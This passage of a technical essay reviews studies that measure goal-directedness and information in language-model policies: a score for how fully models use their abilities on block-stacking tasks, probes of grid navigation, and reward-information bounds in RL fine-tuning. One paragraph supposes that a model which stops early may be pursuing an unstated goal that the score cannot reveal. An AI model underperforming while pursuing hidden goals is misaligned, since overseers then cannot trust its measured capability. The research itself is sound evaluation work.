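A low return can mean that an agent lacks ability or that it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's return with the return it would get by using its abilities fully:

GD = [J(π) − J(π0)] / [J_c − J(π0)]

Here π0 chooses actions uniformly at random, and J_c is the best return of any policy with the model's level of capability. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it does as well as random choice, and a negative score means it does worse.

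Suppose a mouse with poor eyesight sees the cheese on the correct side 80% of the time and always goes where the cheese seems to be. Another mouse sees perfectly but goes the wrong way 20% of the time. Both have a return of 0.6 and a goal part of 0.193 nats. On Everitt and colleagues' measure, the mouse with poor eyesight scores 1 and the other scores 0.6.

The hard part is finding J_c. Everitt and colleagues used block-stacking tasks that divide into subtasks. In one, the model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but every reading has a random error of about 10%. In one run, four readings of the same block ranged from 7.08 to 10.20 cm. The researchers also asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that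 size and stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The average height of its towers is J_c.

In another task, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. In a harder version, it had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

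Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all much weaker than today's best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both still seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness on the two tasks that involved measuring, though the shortfall was within the margin of error. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built poorly matched towers.

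The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about each model. The score also differs from plain performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but they did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their scores were lower.

The Gemini models generally did better when they worked through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation than when they attempted the whole task, so long conversations don't explain most of the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

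The score assumes that a model shows its full ability on the subtasks and understands how they fit together. It also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measuring. A model that stops early could therefore be pursuing another goal. The score can't show this because, like the goal part, it depends on the policy only through its return.

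### Distance from the best policy

Arghal and colleagues looked at individual moves as well as results. When GPT-OSS-20B navigated grids, the share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Every move was optimal in grids without internal walls, compared with 66.6% of moves in mazes.

They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's policy and the optimal one. This is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when the model makes a move that the optimal policy never makes. The 80% mouse's Jensen–Shannon divergence from a mouse that never misses is 0.075 nats. The model's divergence from the optimal policy rose with grid size and wall density.

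The entropy of the model's moves, the measurement closest to an information penalty, also rose in harder grids, so the model's choices were closer to uniform there. But Arghal and colleagues estimated the policy by counting moves over ten runs per grid. If the model visits a square only once, its estimated entropy there is zero and its estimated KL divergence from uniform choice is log 4 (1.386 nats), whatever its true policy.

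They counted moves because the model's own probabilities were uninformative. Once the model finishes reasoning, it gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, even if another run would have chosen a different move. Measuring any reasoning model's information cost from the final answer alone has the same problem.

#### A useless key

Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's behaviour, but adding a key did. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

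In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed the key, which was useless. The model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. If an agent that cared only about the goal would pick it up half the time, this preference alone adds at least 0.061 nats to the residual. The preference may come from an association in the model's training data, since keys in games usually matter.

#### Do behaviour and representations agree?

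The model's moves broadly fit the grid that a probe reconstructed from its activations, and 82.5% of them were optimal on that grid. However, about 87% were optimal on the true grid, so the reconstruction doesn't predict the moves better overall. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because the probe had to output one square each for the agent and the goal, while the model may represent both positions only roughly. Allowing several candidate squares raised the reconstruction's figure above the true grid's. Part of that rise is probably automatic, since more candidates make more moves count as optimal.

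Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the model's reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it, compared with 25% for guessing. From the earlier activations, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about a plan, although, as with the map, the model may not use it to choose its moves.

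### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

A policy that works well in one environment may fail in another, so an observer who learns that a policy is optimal also learns something about the environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) quantify this in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, for an environment with n states and m actions. The observer initially considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely, then learns which deterministic policy earns the most reward. For any reward that is a non-constant function of the state, the policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

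With three states and two actions, a and b, there are eight possible policies. One always chooses a, and another chooses b in state 2 and a elsewhere. For any environment in which the first policy is best, swapping the effects of a and b in state 2 creates an environment in which the second is best, because it now produces the same movements as the first did before the swap.

This swap matches the environments that favour one policy with those that favour the other, and it preserves volume, so the two policies are optimal in equally large sets of environments. The same argument works for any pair of policies, and Harwood and colleagues prove that ties take up no volume. Each of the eight policies is therefore optimal in an eighth of the environments, and learning which one is optimal gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or 2.079 nats. Most of the environment remains unknown, since a full description takes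 12 independent probabilities.

A deterministic policy's KL divergence from a uniform choice between two actions is one bit per step. If the agent visits each of three states once, the total is three bits, which equals the information the policy provides about the environment. Over 30 steps the total rises to 30 bits, but the policy still provides only three bits about the environment. A policy picked blindly has the same divergence per step but provides no information about the environment.

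The theorem can't identify an agent's goal either, because it gives the same value, n log m, for every reward it covers. It applies only to optimal, deterministic policies without memory, and Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal and stochastic policies to future work.

### Information in the reward and in the weights

The reward also carries information from the environment to the training algorithm. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that in reinforcement learning all the useful information is in the reward, because a model's own responses don't show which of them are good. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per response, reached only when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1%, it carries 0.08 bits. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model whole solutions to imitate but doesn't show which details matter.

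Morris and colleagues therefore expected reinforcement learning to need much smaller changes to a model. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes the model's weights and adds a correction built from fixed matrices and a few trainable numbers that many layers can share. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on the school maths problems in GSM8K. With 13 trained parameters, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached 83%.

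The size of this gain is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the untrained model's accuracy as 88.2%, a figure from earlier work. The results across six maths benchmarks are more convincing. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when only 13 parameters were trained and to 55.2% when all of them were, so training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the full improvement.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They tested only maths, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. Qwen may have seen similar problems in its earlier training.

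The 26 bytes are the size of the update, which doesn't determine how much the model's behaviour changed. A small update can still produce a large KL divergence from the original policy. Suppose a mouse has a switch that makes it either choose each turn by coin flip or always turn left. Setting the switch takes one bit, but always turning left diverges from the coin flip by 0.693 nats per turn, or 693 nats over a thousand turns. Conversely, a developer could change billions of weights without changing the model's behaviour.

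### Training on coin flips

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that training on a random reward sometimes improves a model, which couldn't happen if the reward were the only source of useful information. They trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, for 500 updates on arithmetic word problems, giving each response a reward of 0 or 1 by coin flip.

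At the end of pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 79.5 percentage points on average, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. A slightly later checkpoint, after some training on more selective data, started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its accuracy by 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. This checkpoint had the best result of twelve from that later stage. At the worst one, random rewards lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on average.

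Some of the improvement was in how answers were presented. Fifteen random-reward runs from these checkpoints ended above 50%, but all fell below 50% when the answer also had to be in the requested format.

#### Movement without a direction

Mao and colleagues prove that the average gradient under these rewards is zero. For any set of responses, swapping the zeros and ones reverses the gradient, and the original and swapped rewards are equally likely. Each update still moves the policy, in a direction that depends on the model and its prompts.

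Their formula for the spread of these gradients also gives the expected KL divergence produced by one small step of plain gradient ascent. For a small change δ in the parameters, the KL divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. Averaging over the random rewards gives

expected KL ≈ ½ η² (a/G) tr(F²)

where η is the step size, G is the number of responses per prompt and a is the average squared reward after standardization. Take a mouse that turns left or right by coin flip and whose only parameter is the log-odds of turning left. With η = 1 and G = 4, a is 0.875 and F is 1/4, so one update moves the mouse by about 0.007 nats on average. The real runs used a more complicated optimizer, so the formula doesn't give their actual divergence.

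Mao and colleagues measured movement using accuracy and the size of the trained weights. In one experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens and either kept or removed the surrounding maths instructions.

| Training prompts | Average change in accuracy, up or down | Runs that changed by more than 10 points | Size of trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens with maths instructions | 12.59 points | 16 of 32 | 2.099 |
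| Random tokens only | 1.11 points | 0 of 32 | 2.298 |

With the instructions, 4 runs improved by more than 10 points and 12 got worse by that much. Without them, the weights moved slightly further but accuracy hardly changed, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour on a task has changed.

Accuracy scores can also fail to show a change in a model. In another experiment, a model's average score went from 2.5% to 3.1%, which looks like no change. But the scoring rule sometimes took the model's answer from an extra question that the model had invented after finishing the real one. With the invented questions excluded, the model's accuracy had fallen from 41.5% to 28.8%.

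The random-reward runs included a term that compares the model with its starting point, but it didn't work as a KL penalty. The runs put the log-ratio directly in the training loss, which Shah and colleagues found has no effect on average.

### Estimating the goal part from pass rates

None of these five studies computes the goal part or the residual for a large trained model. For a pass-or-fail task, however, pass rates alone give a lower bound on the goal part. If training changes the average pass rate from p to q, the goal part per problem is at least

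q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

This is the KL divergence between the two pass rates. It equals the goal part if the original model was equally likely to solve each problem. Otherwise the goal part is larger, because some problems require more information than others. If the original model always solves 76% of the problems and never solves the rest, no policy with a finite KL divergence from it can reach a 91% pass rate.

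If sampled responses pass at the rates Morris and colleagues report, raising the pass rate from 76% to 91% requires at least 0.076 nats per problem. Their other figures, 88.2% before training and 91.8% after, give a bound of only 0.007 nats, so uncertainty about the baseline changes the bound about elevenfold.

Training on random rewards shows how much the goal part depends on the goal chosen. All policies earn the same average reward from coin flips, so for that reward the goal part is zero and the whole KL divergence is residual. For the goal of answering correctly, the same policy can have a large goal part. In Mao and colleagues' most successful run, accuracy rose from 26% to 89.5%. If its sampled responses improved as much, the goal part for correct answers is at least 0.90 nats. Several other runs fell from 20.5% to zero, which would give them a goal part of at least 0.23 nats. Nothing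 in their training discouraged correct answers, so a positive goal part is not evidence that training rewarded the goal.

Finding the residual also requires the trained model's KL divergence from the original, which a developer can estimate from the trained model's responses. To estimate the goal part itself rather than a lower bound on it, the developer would need the original model's pass rate on each problem. The hardest problems contribute the most information, but if the original model passes one only once in a thousand attempts, even a rough estimate of its pass rate takes thousands of samples.
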